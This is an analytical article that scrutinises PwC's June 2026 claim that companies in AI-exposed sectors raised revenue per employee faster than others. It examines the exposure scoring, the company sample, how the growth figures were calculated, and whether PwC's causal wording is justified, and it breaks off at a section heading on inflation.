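# PwC's 2026 finding that AI-exposed companies are raising productivity faster

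## What PwC reported in June 2026

Revenue per employee grew by 33.5% between 2018 and 2025 at companies in the sectors most exposed to artificial intelligence (AI), and by 24.0% at companies in the least exposed sectors. PwC, an accounting and consulting network, published these figures on 15 June 2026 in its annual Global AI Jobs Barometer. PwC uses revenue per employee as a measure of productivity, and described productivity growth as "40% higher" at the most exposed companies (33.5 is about 1.4 times 24.0). The gap between the two groups has roughly tripled since 2022, the year from which PwC dates the surge in AI use. By 2022, revenue per employee had grown by 21.8% since 2018 at the most exposed companies and by 18.7% at the least exposed.

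PwC's member firms sell audit, tax and consulting services. Their combined revenue was US$60.2 billion in the year to June 2026, according to PwC's *Transform Today, Build Tomorrow*. Economists at PwC UK did the research for the Barometer. PwC published the results as a findings document of charts and notes, a longer prose report and a web page, all titled *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026). It announced them in a press release, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), and explained its calculations in the *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer Methodology* (2026).

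### Where the figures come from

Most of the Barometer concerns job advertisements. PwC analysed more than one billion of them from 27 countries and territories on six continents, using data from Lightcast, a company that collects online postings. By PwC's count, 449 million of the advertisements come from the United States and 122 million from the United Kingdom, together slightly more than half of the total.

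PwC based the productivity result on company accounts, not on the advertisements. The accounts came from Orbis, a commercial database, where PwC found usable revenue and headcount figures for 52,274 companies. It combined them with a measure of how exposed each sector is to AI, which it worked out from descriptions of the abilities that different occupations require.

This separation is easy to miss, partly because PwC blurred it. On the cover of the findings document, PwC wrote that it examined over a billion advertisements "to reveal how AI is affecting jobs, skills, wages, and labour productivity". Cyprus Mail's *AI creates a two track global labour market says PwC* (2026) even presented faster hiring at exposed companies as a finding from the advertisements, although PwC measured company headcount in Orbis too. The reliability of the 33.5% and 24.0% figures therefore depends on the company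 accounts and exposure scores behind them, not on the size of the advertisement data.

### The terms

AI exposure means how far AI could be applied to the work done in a job or sector, while AI adoption means that a company or its workers actually use it. PwC measured only exposure. It gave each company the score of its sector, so an insurer that has banned every AI tool counts among the most exposed companies, as does a competitor that uses AI all day. PwC's methodology explains that a high score means a larger share of work in occupations "where AI capabilities are relevant". On its web page, PwC notes that energy, utilities and resources companies have lower exposure than some other sectors, yet they are hiring more workers with AI skills. Researchers have to ask companies about their AI use to measure adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000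 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI.

PwC ranked its companies by exposure score and divided them into four equal groups, or quartiles. "Most exposed" refers to the top quartile and "least exposed" to the bottom one. The comparison excludes the middle half of the companies.

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, and statisticians usually remove price changes before calculating its growth. PwC instead uses revenue per employee, which is sales divided by headcount, and describes no correction for prices in its methodology. Suppose a bakery with ten staff sells 200,000 loaves a year at $5 each, which makes $100,000 of revenue per employee. If it raises the price to $6 and sells the same number of loaves, PwC's measure would rise by 20%, while labour productivity adjusted for prices would not change because the bakery still produces 20,000 loaves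 per employee.

PwC calls the measure turnover per employee in the notes to its charts, "topline productivity growth (measured in revenue per employee)" in the prose report, and "labour productivity" in the press release, where it never mentions that it divided sales by headcount. A journalist who read only the release would have had no reason to suspect that prices could affect the result.

Percentages and percentage points are also easy to confuse. A bank that raises its savings rate from 2% to 3% has raised it by one percentage point, or 50%. Likewise, 33.5% is 9.5 percentage points, or 40%, higher than 24.0%. A reader who sees only the 40% may mistake it for the growth itself, or for the amount by which exposed companies now out-produce the rest.

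### The job advertisements

PwC gave most of its publicity to a different finding, that AI is creating a "two-track" labour market. It sorted occupations by how AI changes the expertise they require, using data from the researchers Teeselink and Carey. In "professionalised" jobs, AI takes over the simpler tasks, as when software screens CVs and the recruiter spends more time negotiating contracts. In "democratised" jobs, AI takes over the harder tasks, as when it manages the inventory and leaves the inventory clerk to move stock. PwC classed 22% of advertised jobs as professionalised, 52% as democratised and the remaining 26% as hardly affected by AI. Postings rose by 39% for professionalised jobs and 17% for democratised ones between 2018 and 2025. Advertised salaries rose by 37% and 26% respectively from 2021, and PwC divided these figures to report "42% faster" growth, the same method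 that produced its 40%. PwC explains the pattern by comparing AI to the spreadsheets of the 1980s, which took over much of the skilled work of bookkeepers, whose numbers then declined, and gave financial analysts a tool that increased demand for them.

PwC discusses some exceptions to the pattern. Managing child care services is a democratised job, yet postings for it have grown by 111% since 2019, which PwC attributes to unmet demand for child care and a wider pool of people who can now do the work. PwC labels the growth figures "global", but they cover only the six countries with data going back to 2012, and they count job advertisements, not people in work. Professionalised and democratised jobs are both exposed to AI, and a single company in an exposed sector may well employ both recruiters and software developers, whom PwC places on opposite tracks. Because the two-track finding compares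 exposed jobs with each other, it can neither confirm nor undermine the productivity result, which compares exposed and unexposed sectors.

### How PwC worded the result

In the findings document, PwC heads the productivity chart with the claim that AI is "strongly linked" to significant gains, a correlation the data can support. In the press release, PwC made a causal claim, writing that AI "is driving a productivity boom". The other versions also use causal wording. The web page opens with "AI boosts productivity, wages, and hiring", and a week later PwC's Indonesian firm introduced the results in *2026 AI Global Jobs Barometer* (2026) with "AI is driving big productivity gains for companies".

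The overstatement is in PwC's findings document as well as its publicity. The summary page includes the phrase "AI is driving productivity" a few lines above "strongly linked". PwC was more careful elsewhere in the document. One chart shows that job advertisements for early-career workers have stayed flat in the occupations most exposed to AI while growing in all the others. Beneath it, PwC wrote that "this is not to say AI is causing these impacts", and that other shocks or features of those occupations may have contributed. PwC did not repeat this caution beside the productivity chart, although it applies there too, since an exposed sector may have grown faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

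In the press release, PwC also changed the meaning of exposure by calling companies in the top quartile "most able to use AI" and those in the bottom quartile "least able to use AI". The exposure score doesn't measure ability. A waste company with excellent engineers and a large AI budget is "least able" on this wording because of its sector. Cyprus Mail repeated the phrase "most able to use AI" without mentioning that PwC had assigned exposure by sector.

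Another figure led to a larger error. PwC reported that revenue per employee had grown by 163% at what it calls "superstar" companies, the 20% of the most exposed companies where that growth was fastest. The body of the press release attributes the figure to this top 20%, but the bullet points above it refer to "'Super-star companies' most exposed to AI", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean the whole group. The technology news site Tech.co read it that way on the day of publication. Its headline, *Companies Most Exposed to AI See 163% Growth in Productivity* (Mousicos, 2026), gives all the most exposed companies a growth rate nearly five times the one PwC found for them. Further down, the article reports the correct 34% for companies in the most exposed sectors, without explaining why this is incompatible with the headline.

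### PwC's explanation

PwC argues that exposed companies are ahead because the best of them use AI to grow, and not only to cut costs. Its first piece of evidence is that headcount also rose faster at the most exposed companies. Revenue per employee can rise because sales grow or because staff leave. These companies were adding staff, so their sales must have grown faster than their headcount, and PwC says they "appear to be using AI to fuel growth". The sales growth follows from the figures, but PwC is inferring that AI caused it, because the company accounts do not record whether anyone used AI.

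PwC used a separate survey to find out what the leading companies do differently. *Want ROI from AI?* (Atkinson, Koops and Wood, 2026) reported answers from 1,217 senior executives, who stated how much revenue and cost saving their companies had gained from AI. A fifth of the companies accounted for 74% of the gains. These "AI leaders" differed most from the rest in using AI to pursue business across the boundaries of their industry. One of the article's examples is the tractor maker John Deere, which fitted crop sprayers with cameras that recognise weeds and then let farmers pay according to results. John Deere was selling something new, whereas an insurer that used AI to process the same claims more quickly would be cutting costs.

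The survey makes PwC's explanation plausible but only weakly supports the Barometer's result. Executives supplied their own estimates of what AI had earned them, and PwC drew the sample mainly from listed companies, three-quarters of them with revenue of US$1 billion or more. PwC also does not show that the AI leaders in the survey are the same companies as the superstars in Orbis, or even similar ones. A superstar's growth might come from AI, a merger or a popular product. PwC also cites its latest survey of chief executives, in which only 8% said that AI had brought more than a slight increase in revenue over the past year. PwC reads this as a sign that a few companies are far ahead of the rest, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI accounts for much of a gap measured across a quarter of the companies in the sample.

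The Barometer cites the survey's finding that 32% of AI leaders expect to increase headcount by 5% or more, against 17% of underperformers, and concludes that AI "may actually be a job expander". It leaves out the survey report's finding that 48% of AI leaders expect AI to reduce their headcount by at least 5%, which means more leaders expect cuts of that size than increases.

PwC has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI consultancy, from choosing models to building them into a client's operations. Several of the success stories in the survey report describe systems that PwC helped clients build. In the Barometer, PwC advises business leaders to invest in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and links to its own pages on AI agents. The page that presents the survey, PwC's *Decoding ROI from AI*, intersperses the findings with invitations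 to "Get in touch with PwC". Joe Atkinson, PwC's global chief AI officer, co-wrote the survey article and is one of the Barometer's two sponsoring partners. None of this makes the figures wrong, and PwC published enough of its method, including the number of companies it removed at each step, for outsiders to check a good part of the work.

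## How PwC scores a company's exposure to AI

PwC sorted companies by AI exposure using an index that predates ChatGPT. In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) scored occupations by the human abilities they require, then averaged those scores over each industry's workforce. PwC updated this index for the 2026 Barometer.

### The occupation score

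Felten and colleagues started from ten applications of AI in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had recorded progress since 2010. The applications are abstract strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and instrumental music recognition. The researchers took the human abilities from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes every occupation using the same 52 abilities, among them oral expression, deductive reasoning and static strength.

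The researchers then surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, about how closely each application relates to each ability. The survey produced 520 ratings between 0 and 1. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings. If every application had a rating of 0.5 for oral expression, for example, that ability's exposure would be 5 out of a possible 10.

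An occupation's score is an average of the 52 ability exposures, with more weight on the abilities that the occupation needs most. O\*NET rates both the importance of each ability to an occupation, up to 5, and the level required, up to 7. Felten and colleagues divided each rating by its maximum and multiplied the two. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a level of 4.88, so its weight is 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Static strength has a level of 0 and therefore no weight. With A for an ability's exposure, L for its level and I for its importance, the formula is:

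Occupation score = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I), with both sums taken over all 52 abilities.

The division stops an occupation from scoring highly just because it requires many abilities. Surgeons need steady hands and good eyesight as well as reasoning, and before the division they had the third-highest total of any occupation, slightly above physicists. After the division, physicists ranked 61st of 774 occupations and surgeons ranked 387th.

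Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries were the most exposed occupations, while dancers and fitness trainers were the least exposed. The ranking mostly reflects how much of a job is mental work, because all ten AI applications relate most strongly to cognitive abilities. Felten and colleagues took no position on whether AI would replace or help people in exposed occupations.

The ten applications count equally, which is a weakness because recognising instrumental music matters as much as language modelling, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers expected this objection and found that other sets of applications gave largely consistent scores. Individual occupations can still change rank considerably. When the researchers adapted the index to language modelling alone in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), telemarketers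 were among the most exposed occupations, although they had not been in the top 20 two years earlier.

### What PwC changed

PwC followed the same steps with newer inputs. It used updated O\*NET data because some occupations have appeared and others have changed since 2018–19. Specialists from its Data & AI team also rated the applications again because, according to PwC, AI can now do a wider range of cognitive and creative work than it could in 2018.

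PwC illustrates the calculation with lawyers, whose most important abilities are oral expression, written comprehension and deductive reasoning. Their raw score of 6.85 became 0.974 when PwC rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled score means that lawyers are close to the top of the range of occupations, not that AI can do 97% of a lawyer's work. The raw score, which is out of 10 if PwC kept the original rating scale, better reflects how relevant the raters thought AI was.

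PwC's methodology doesn't include the new ratings or the number of people who made them, whereas Felten and colleagues published their full table. PwC's raters work for a company that sells AI services, and they may overestimate what AI can do. A general overestimate would make little difference, because PwC uses the scores only to rank sectors, and raising every score equally doesn't change the ranking. Overrating particular abilities, such as written comprehension, could change the ranking. Felten and colleagues ran a check on their own survey that offers some reassurance: the ratings stayed consistent when they kept only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering.

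### From occupations to companies

A sector's score is the average of its occupation scores, weighted by employment. Suppose the only occupations are office clerks, who score 0.9, and maintenance workers, who score 0.1. If clerks make up 90% of the insurance workforce, that sector scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they make up 20% of the waste treatment workforce, that sector scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

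PwC used UK employment data and industry codes, whereas Felten and colleagues used US employment data and the North American industry codes, known as NAICS. Companies in Orbis have NAICS codes, so PwC had to match the two systems, and it dropped 41,096 companies whose code had no direct match. It then applied the sector scores to companies worldwide, which assumes that a sector employs the same mix of occupations everywhere as it does in Britain. If British clothing manufacturers employed mostly designers and buyers, a foreign clothing manufacturer that employed mostly sewing machinists would still get a score based on designers and buyers.

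PwC gives each sector one score, so its comparison cannot show whether growth came from the companies that use AI. For example, two insurers of equal size might keep their headcounts the same while one gives AI tools to all its claims handlers in 2023 and the other bans them. If revenue per employee grows by 50% at the first and 17% at the second, their combined growth is 33.5%, the figure PwC reported for the most exposed companies. The combined figure would be the same if the insurer that banned AI grew by 50% and the other by 17%.

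The score also stays fixed from 2018 to 2025, so it doesn't reflect when a company started using AI. And although PwC had data on 52,274 companies, it had only one exposure score per sector. A boom in one large sector, such as software, could therefore raise growth for the top quartile as a whole.

PwC names only a few sectors in each group. It gives architecture and insurance as examples of high exposure, and mining and waste treatment as examples of low exposure. A note under PwC's productivity chart refers readers to an appendix for the full list, but the appendix doesn't contain one, so the original industry ranking is the best available guide. In 2021 the highest-scoring industries included securities, accounting, insurance, legal services and software publishing. The lowest-scoring included crop support, building services, several kinds of construction, warehousing and waste collection.

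### A different way to rank occupations

Many researchers now score the tasks in a job rather than the abilities it requires. The most widely used index of this kind is by Eloundou and colleagues. In 2023, they had the language model GPT-4 judge whether AI could at least halve the time needed for each task in O\*NET without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general AI system would be enough, 0.5 if the system would also need extra software or the ability to process images, and 0 if AI could not save that much time.

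The 0.5 credit for tasks that need extra software is a judgement, and it affects the results. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a similar index with seven newer models. Their main version counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index when they kept the half credit, but more when they gave those tasks no credit. They concluded that no data can settle how much credit such tasks deserve.

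*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026) presents a more recent task index. The researchers divided the O\*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces. They then used language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to rate how much time AI could save on each piece, whether it could complete the work alone and whether a person would keep an advantage. They repeated the ratings for four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded chatbots to today's AI agents, and ranked occupations by how much their exposure had risen.

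The two rankings differ most at the top. Computer programmers, proofreaders, database administrators and technical writers lead the newer list. None of its top ten occupations appears in the top 20 that Felten and colleagues published in 2021, which are mostly financial, legal and academic jobs. The lists largely agree at the bottom, where roofers, plasterers, cement masons and fence erectors are among the least exposed in both.

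PwC's least exposed group would probably look much the same under another index, but this is less certain for the most exposed group. Averaging over whole sectors should make the choice of index matter less, however. Software publishing and computer systems design were among the 20 most exposed industries in 2021, even though programmers were not among the 20 most exposed occupations. Legal services and securities also stayed at the top when Felten and colleagues adapted their index to language models.

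PwC's productivity figures come from a single index. PwC could have tested how much the choice of index matters by repeating its comparison with a second one. *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study of employment by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, used five measures of exposure and reported consistent findings across all of them.

### Exposure and actual use

In the previous year's Barometer, *The Fearless Future* (2025), PwC defended its use of exposure as "a proxy for AI uptake", warned that actual use may lag behind exposure, and suggested that the effects may grow as more companies use AI. That position is reasonable, but PwC departed from it on the same page by using "AI-powered" as an equivalent term for "AI-exposed", which treats companies and workers that could use AI as if they already did.

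An occupation's exposure to AI predicts fairly well what share of its workers use it. Dominski and colleagues compared several exposure indices with a survey of American workers from August 2025 to May 2026, which had enough respondents in 141 occupations. The share of workers in an occupation who used generative AI had a correlation of 0.70 with the language-model version of the Felten index and 0.73 with the index by Eloundou and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect match. The Felten version accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations. Dominski and colleagues' own score for pre-chatbot AI had a correlation of about zero, which supports PwC's decision to replace the older ratings. PwC's methodology does not include a similar test of its updated index.

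In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) found a similar pattern in a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of jobs used generative AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth, so most workers in highly exposed jobs still did not use it. The link between exposure and use weakened by about half after Henseke adjusted for education, computer use, industry and workplace. An exposure score therefore partly reflects the greater use of AI by educated people who work at computers. Use also ranged from under 3% of workers in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg, but PwC gives each sector the same score in every country.

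Official figures on companies' AI use broadly match the industry ranking of Felten and colleagues, though many companies in every sector don't use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The share was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses earlier data from the same survey, also places professional services and education among the leading sectors, with agriculture, transportation and construction behind.

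These percentages give a two-person firm the same weight as a multinational, whereas PwC included only companies with revenue of at least US$50 million. Large companies use AI more. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it between November 2025 and January 2026. At least 40% of very large firms in these highly exposed sectors reported no use. A survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues found higher use, at 69% of all firms. The Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks, which may explain part of the difference.

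According to data.europa.eu, the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. This figure is less useful for checking PwC's ranking because, as Henseke notes, it leaves out agriculture, mining and finance. Insurance and mining are two of the sectors PwC uses as examples of high and low exposure.

AI developers publish another kind of evidence, based on what people ask their systems to do. It is detailed, but it describes only the customers of one product. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude and 52% of conversations by business customers, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut estimated how exposure relates to employment, switching from consumer to business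 conversations changed the sign of the estimate.

Anthropic's measure of use also partly depends on the exposure indices. Mouchel and colleagues explain that it counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had already rated it as exposed. A task rated zero stays at zero in Anthropic's measure no matter how often people use Claude for it, so some agreement between exposure and use is guaranteed.

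PwC is right that a gap between exposure and use could hide some of AI's effect. Suppose that 55% of the most exposed companies and 15% of the least exposed use AI, a difference of 40 percentage points, and that AI raises growth equally at every company that uses it. To explain the whole 9.5-point gap in revenue growth per employee, AI would have to add about 24 points to growth at each of those companies (9.5 ÷ 0.40). That is much more than the gap itself, as PwC's argument implies. It is also a lot to expect from AI, since it equals the entire growth of the least exposed companies since 2018.

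The proxy can also make AI's effect look larger than it is, because exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. Dominski and colleagues found that in the quarter of occupations where exposure had risen most, 63% of workers had a bachelor's degree and average pay was about $46 an hour. In the quarter where it had risen least, the figures were 11% and about $21. Anything else that favoured educated office work after 2018 would also have favoured PwC's most exposed companies. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) cites Lambert and Schindler's related objection that exposure scores are linked to the use of other software and to remote work.

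Exposure is an especially poor guide to companies' actual AI use in the early years of PwC's comparison. Few companies used AI in 2021, if the EU figure of 7.7% is typical. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts the US share at around 9% as late as mid-2025, although the Census Bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. Yet by 2022 the most exposed companies were already 3.1 percentage points ahead in PwC's data.

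## How PwC compared the company accounts

PwC began with 144,524 companies in Orbis that had revenue of at least US$50 million. It ended with 52,274, just over a third of them, after removing those whose records it could not use.

| Step | Companies removed | Companies left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set, with revenue of at least $50 million | – | 144,524 |
| Missing or incomplete industry code | 1,893 | 142,631 |
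| Industry code with no match in PwC's exposure index | 41,096 | 101,535 |
| No revenue or headcount for 2018 or for 2024/25 | 47,780 | 53,755 |
| Fewer than ten employees | 1,447 | 52,308 |
| Zero or negative revenue | 34 | 52,274 |

Two steps account for 96% of the dropped companies. In the larger one, PwC dropped 47,780 companies, nearly half of those still in the sample, because Orbis lacked their revenue or headcount at the start or end of the period. Requiring data at both dates means PwC compares the same companies, so growth can't come from new companies entering the database. But it also excludes any company founded in 2019 or closed in 2023, and the survivors may have done better than average.

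The other large loss was the 41,096 companies whose American industry code had no British match. PwC doesn't list these codes. If they included a large, slow-growing office industry, for example, the figure for the most exposed companies would be too high.

The smaller removals are easier to defend. A company with $50 million of revenue and nine employees has sales of more than $5.5 million per employee, and is more likely to be a holding company than an ordinary business. PwC also needed data on staff costs to compare pay, which reduced that sample to 38,961 companies, so the pay and productivity results cover partly different companies.

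Dividing 52,274 companies into quarters by exposure score puts about 13,000 in each. PwC names software development, finance and engineering among the most exposed sectors. It offers the exposure dataset on request, according to a note in its *Energy, Utilities and Resources Analysis* (2026), one of several sector supplements to the Barometer. PwC published the number of job advertisements from each country, but not the number of companies. American companies might make up a larger share of the most exposed group than of the least exposed group. If so, a strong US economy would widen the gap between the groups even if AI had no effect.

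### Adding up revenue and headcount

To calculate growth, PwC adds up the revenue of every company in a quarter and divides it by the total number of people they employ. It does this for 2018 and for a later year, then takes the percentage change:

Group revenue per employee = total revenue of the group ÷ total headcount of the group

Growth since 2018 = (group revenue per employee in the later year ÷ group revenue per employee in 2018) − 1

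Large companies dominate a figure calculated in this way. Suppose a group consists of a bank with 9,900 employees and an insurer with 100. Both start with revenue of $500,000 per employee, for a total of $5 billion, and their staff numbers don't change. If the insurer doubles its revenue and the bank's stays the same, total revenue rises to $5.05 billion and PwC's method gives growth of 1%. If the bank's revenue rises by 40% and the insurer's stays the same, the method gives growth of 39.6%. A simple average of the two companies' growth rates would be 50% in the first case and 20% in the second.

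Pooling is reasonable for a claim about workforce productivity, since the bank employs 99% of the people. But a few hundred very large companies, out of 52,274, could largely determine both growth figures, and PwC doesn't report medians or results by company size. In *AI-exposed sectors see pay and productivity uplift* (2025), a press release about the previous edition, PwC economist Mehdi Sahneh, who also worked on the 2026 edition, said that "super large businesses" had driven the higher growth in exposed sectors.

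A group's average revenue per employee can also rise without rising at any company in it. Suppose a software company has revenue of $500,000 per employee, a call-centre operator has $100,000, and each employs 1,000 people. Their combined average is $300,000. If the software company doubles both its sales and its staff while the call-centre operator stays the same, neither company's revenue per employee changes, but the average rises 22%, to about $367,000. Headcount grew strongly in PwC's most exposed group, so some of the 33.5% may have come from this kind of shift. PwC could have checked by calculating how much of the growth took place within companies.

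### Ways of stating the gap

PwC published growth figures for four years, all measured from 2018. The last two columns below follow from them.

| Year | Most exposed | Least exposed | Difference (percentage points) | Rise at the most exposed relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21.8% | 18.7% | 3.1 | 2.6% |
| 2023 | 23.7% | 20.4% | 3.3 | 2.7% |
| 2024 | 28.8% | 22.9% | 5.9 | 4.8% |
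| 2025 | 33.5% | 24.0% | 9.5 | 7.7% |

PwC's preferred figure, 40% higher growth, compares two growth rates but doesn't show how large either rate is. Growth of 3.35% would also be about 40% higher than growth of 2.4%.

The gap of 9.5 percentage points built up over seven years. Growth of 33.5% over that time is a compound rate of about 4.2% a year, and growth of 24.0% is about 3.1% a year. The most exposed companies grew about 1.1 percentage points faster per year on average.

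PwC highlights on its chart that the lead has tripled since 2022, but it started from a small gap of 3.1 points. A gap in cumulative growth also tends to widen even when one group's annual advantage stays the same.

The most useful comparison is directly between the two groups' revenue per employee. If both had $100,000 per employee in 2018, the most exposed companies would have $133,500 by 2025 and the least exposed $124,000. Revenue per employee at the most exposed companies therefore rose by about 7.7% relative to the least exposed (133,500 ÷ 124,000 ≈ 1.077). That percentage doesn't depend on the starting amounts, which PwC hasn't published. PwC writes on its website that the most exposed companies "show much stronger labour productivity", which a reader could take to mean that they produce more per worker, but growth rates alone can't establish that.

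### Growth after 2022

By 2022, revenue per employee at the most exposed companies had risen by 2.6% relative to the least exposed. Dividing 1.077 by 1.026 gives a further rise of about 5% between 2022 and 2025. Any effect of AI should appear in this later rise, since PwC dates the surge in AI use from 2022 and few companies used AI before then.

This figure is much smaller than 40%, though still substantial for three years. It is also an average that includes companies that don't use AI, so at the 55% and 15% rates of AI use assumed earlier, AI would need to have raised revenue per employee by about 12.5% at each company that used it.

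Growth slowed in both groups after 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the "productivity boom" that PwC announced in its press release. At the most exposed companies, growth fell from about 5.1% a year between 2018 and 2022 to 3.1% a year between 2022 and 2025. At the least exposed, it fell from 4.4% to 1.5%. The gap widened because the least exposed companies slowed down more. High inflation lifted sales in the earlier period, so growth in actual output may have slowed less than these figures suggest, but the revenue figures show no acceleration.

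The timing of the gap is more favourable to PwC. In 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, revenue per employee grew by about 1.5% at both the most and least exposed companies. It then grew faster at the most exposed, by 4.1% against 2.1% in 2024 and by 3.6% against 0.9% in 2025. A delay of about a year would make sense if companies needed time to put AI to use. But the same pattern would appear if demand for software or financial services had picked up in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI.

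### Growth by sector

PwC's sector supplements give growth rates for eight broad sectors, and growth doesn't rise steadily with exposure. *Technology, Media and Telecoms (TMT) Analysis* (2026) reports 42% growth for the second most exposed sector, 13 points more than for any other. Financial services is the most exposed sector, but *Financial Services and Private Equity & Principal Investors* (2026) reports growth of only 23%. Professional services ranks third for exposure and grew by 21%, according to *Professional Services Analysis* (2026).

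The least exposed sector, energy, utilities and resources, grew by 19%. PwC's *Manufacturing Analysis* (2026) reports that manufacturing, also in the lower part of the exposure ranking, had the weakest growth of the eight sectors at 16%. Financial and professional services grew slightly faster than these two sectors, while technology, media and telecoms grew far faster than any other sector.

The technology sector could account for much of PwC's main result. As a rough example, a group in which half the companies grew by 42% and the other half by 22% would average 32% growth, close to the 33.5% that PwC reported for its most exposed group. Yet half of its companies would have grown more slowly than PwC's least exposed group. The sector figures can't be used to measure the size of this effect, because PwC calculated them differently, working out each company's growth before combining the results.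 PwC could measure it by repeating the main comparison without technology companies.

PwC takes the size of the technology sector's lead as a sign that "deep integration of AI" is driving productivity there. But it also describes the sector as a producer of AI. A company that sells more AI software will have higher revenue per employee even if its own staff work as they did before.

Elsewhere, PwC uses AI exposure to explain the sector figures, whatever they are. It links "notable" growth of 21% in professional services to high exposure and "more modest" growth of 19% in energy, utilities and resources to low exposure, though the figures are only two points apart.

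### What PwC leaves unclear

The productivity chart is labelled "average firm growth rate", which normally means the average of the companies' individual growth rates. PwC's methodology instead describes the pooled calculation. The methodology is probably correct, because it gives the steps explicitly.

To limit the effect of extreme cases, PwC winsorised the data. It raised the figures for the 1% of companies with the lowest productivity growth to the 1st percentile and lowered those for the top 1% to the 99th. That would affect roughly 520 companies at each end. But capping growth rates would not change a calculation that divides total revenue by total headcount, because that calculation doesn't use the growth rates of individual companies. PwC may have used the capped values only for its sector and "superstar" figures, which do require a growth rate for each company. If so, nothing in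 the main comparison limits the influence of a very large company with an exceptional year or a merger.

The $50 million revenue filter raises a different problem, because PwC doesn't say which year it applies to. Suppose one company grew from $30 million to $60 million between 2018 and 2025, while another shrank from $60 million to $30 million. A filter on 2025 revenue would keep the first and exclude the second, which would exaggerate growth. A filter on 2018 revenue would do the opposite. The bias would matter little if it affected both groups equally, but exposed sectors such as software may well contain more companies that grew quickly from a small base. Pooling reduces the problem because companies near the threshold carry little weight.

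Where a company had no 2025 accounts in Orbis, PwC used its 2024 figures instead, and it doesn't say how often this happened. These companies show no growth in 2025. If the least exposed group had more of them, part of its weak 0.9% growth that year would be an artefact. For example, suppose PwC used 2024 accounts for half of that group and for none of the most exposed group. The least exposed companies with real 2025 accounts would then have grown by about 25.1% since 2018, and if the rest had grown at the same rate, the gap would be 8.4 points. If more of the missing accounts belonged to the most exposed group, the true gap would be larger than 9.5 points.

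The figures for 2022 and 2023 are similarly uncertain. PwC required each company to have data for 2018 and for 2024 or 2025, but mentions no such requirement for the years between. Some companies may therefore be missing from the 2022 totals, which are the baseline for the claim that the lead has tripled.

PwC also gives no details on how it converted currencies. Adding up the revenue of companies in 27 countries requires a common currency, presumably the US dollar given the $50 million threshold. If PwC used each year's exchange rate, a Japanese company with constant sales in yen would appear to shrink whenever the yen fell against the dollar. This could affect the gap between the two groups if their mix of countries differs.

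The largest omission is that PwC reports nothing for the middle two quarters of companies ranked by AI exposure, although it published all four in its 2025 edition. If AI were behind the result, growth should generally rise with exposure across the four quarters. If the second most exposed quarter had grown more slowly than the least exposed, something specific to the top quarter, such as the success of large technology companies, would be a more likely explanation.

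### From a widening gap to a cause

PwC compares changes over time, which removes some differences between the groups. An insurer usually has much higher revenue per employee than a cleaning company, but a permanent difference like that can't by itself make one grow faster than the other. The comparison can therefore show that two groups of sectors have diverged, and the figures indicate that they have. PwC's website accurately describes this as "a clear correlation with AI exposure".

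To conclude that AI caused the widening, PwC would have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate after 2022. That assumption is doubtful because the most exposed companies were already ahead in growth before 2022. PwC acknowledged in its press release on the 2025 edition that "factors beyond AI are contributing to these results".

Researchers usually test such an assumption by checking whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. PwC's data should allow this, but its chart starts in 2022 and omits 2019 to 2021, so readers can't tell whether the early lead grew gradually or opened suddenly during the pandemic. If it grew gradually and would have continued at the same pace, it would have added about 2% to relative revenue per employee between 2022 and 2025, leaving about 3% for AI and everything else that changed after 2022. If it opened suddenly and then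 stopped growing, the whole 5% would still need an explanation.

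## Other explanations for the gap in revenue per employee

PwC's best argument for crediting AI is that the most exposed companies extended their lead every year after 2022, as AI use spread. Any other explanation must affect exposed and unexposed sectors differently, and its effect must grow after 2022, mainly in 2024 and 2025, when most of the widening happened. General inflation doesn't fit this pattern, but rising sales at companies that sell AI fit it as well as the use of AI does.

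### General inflation

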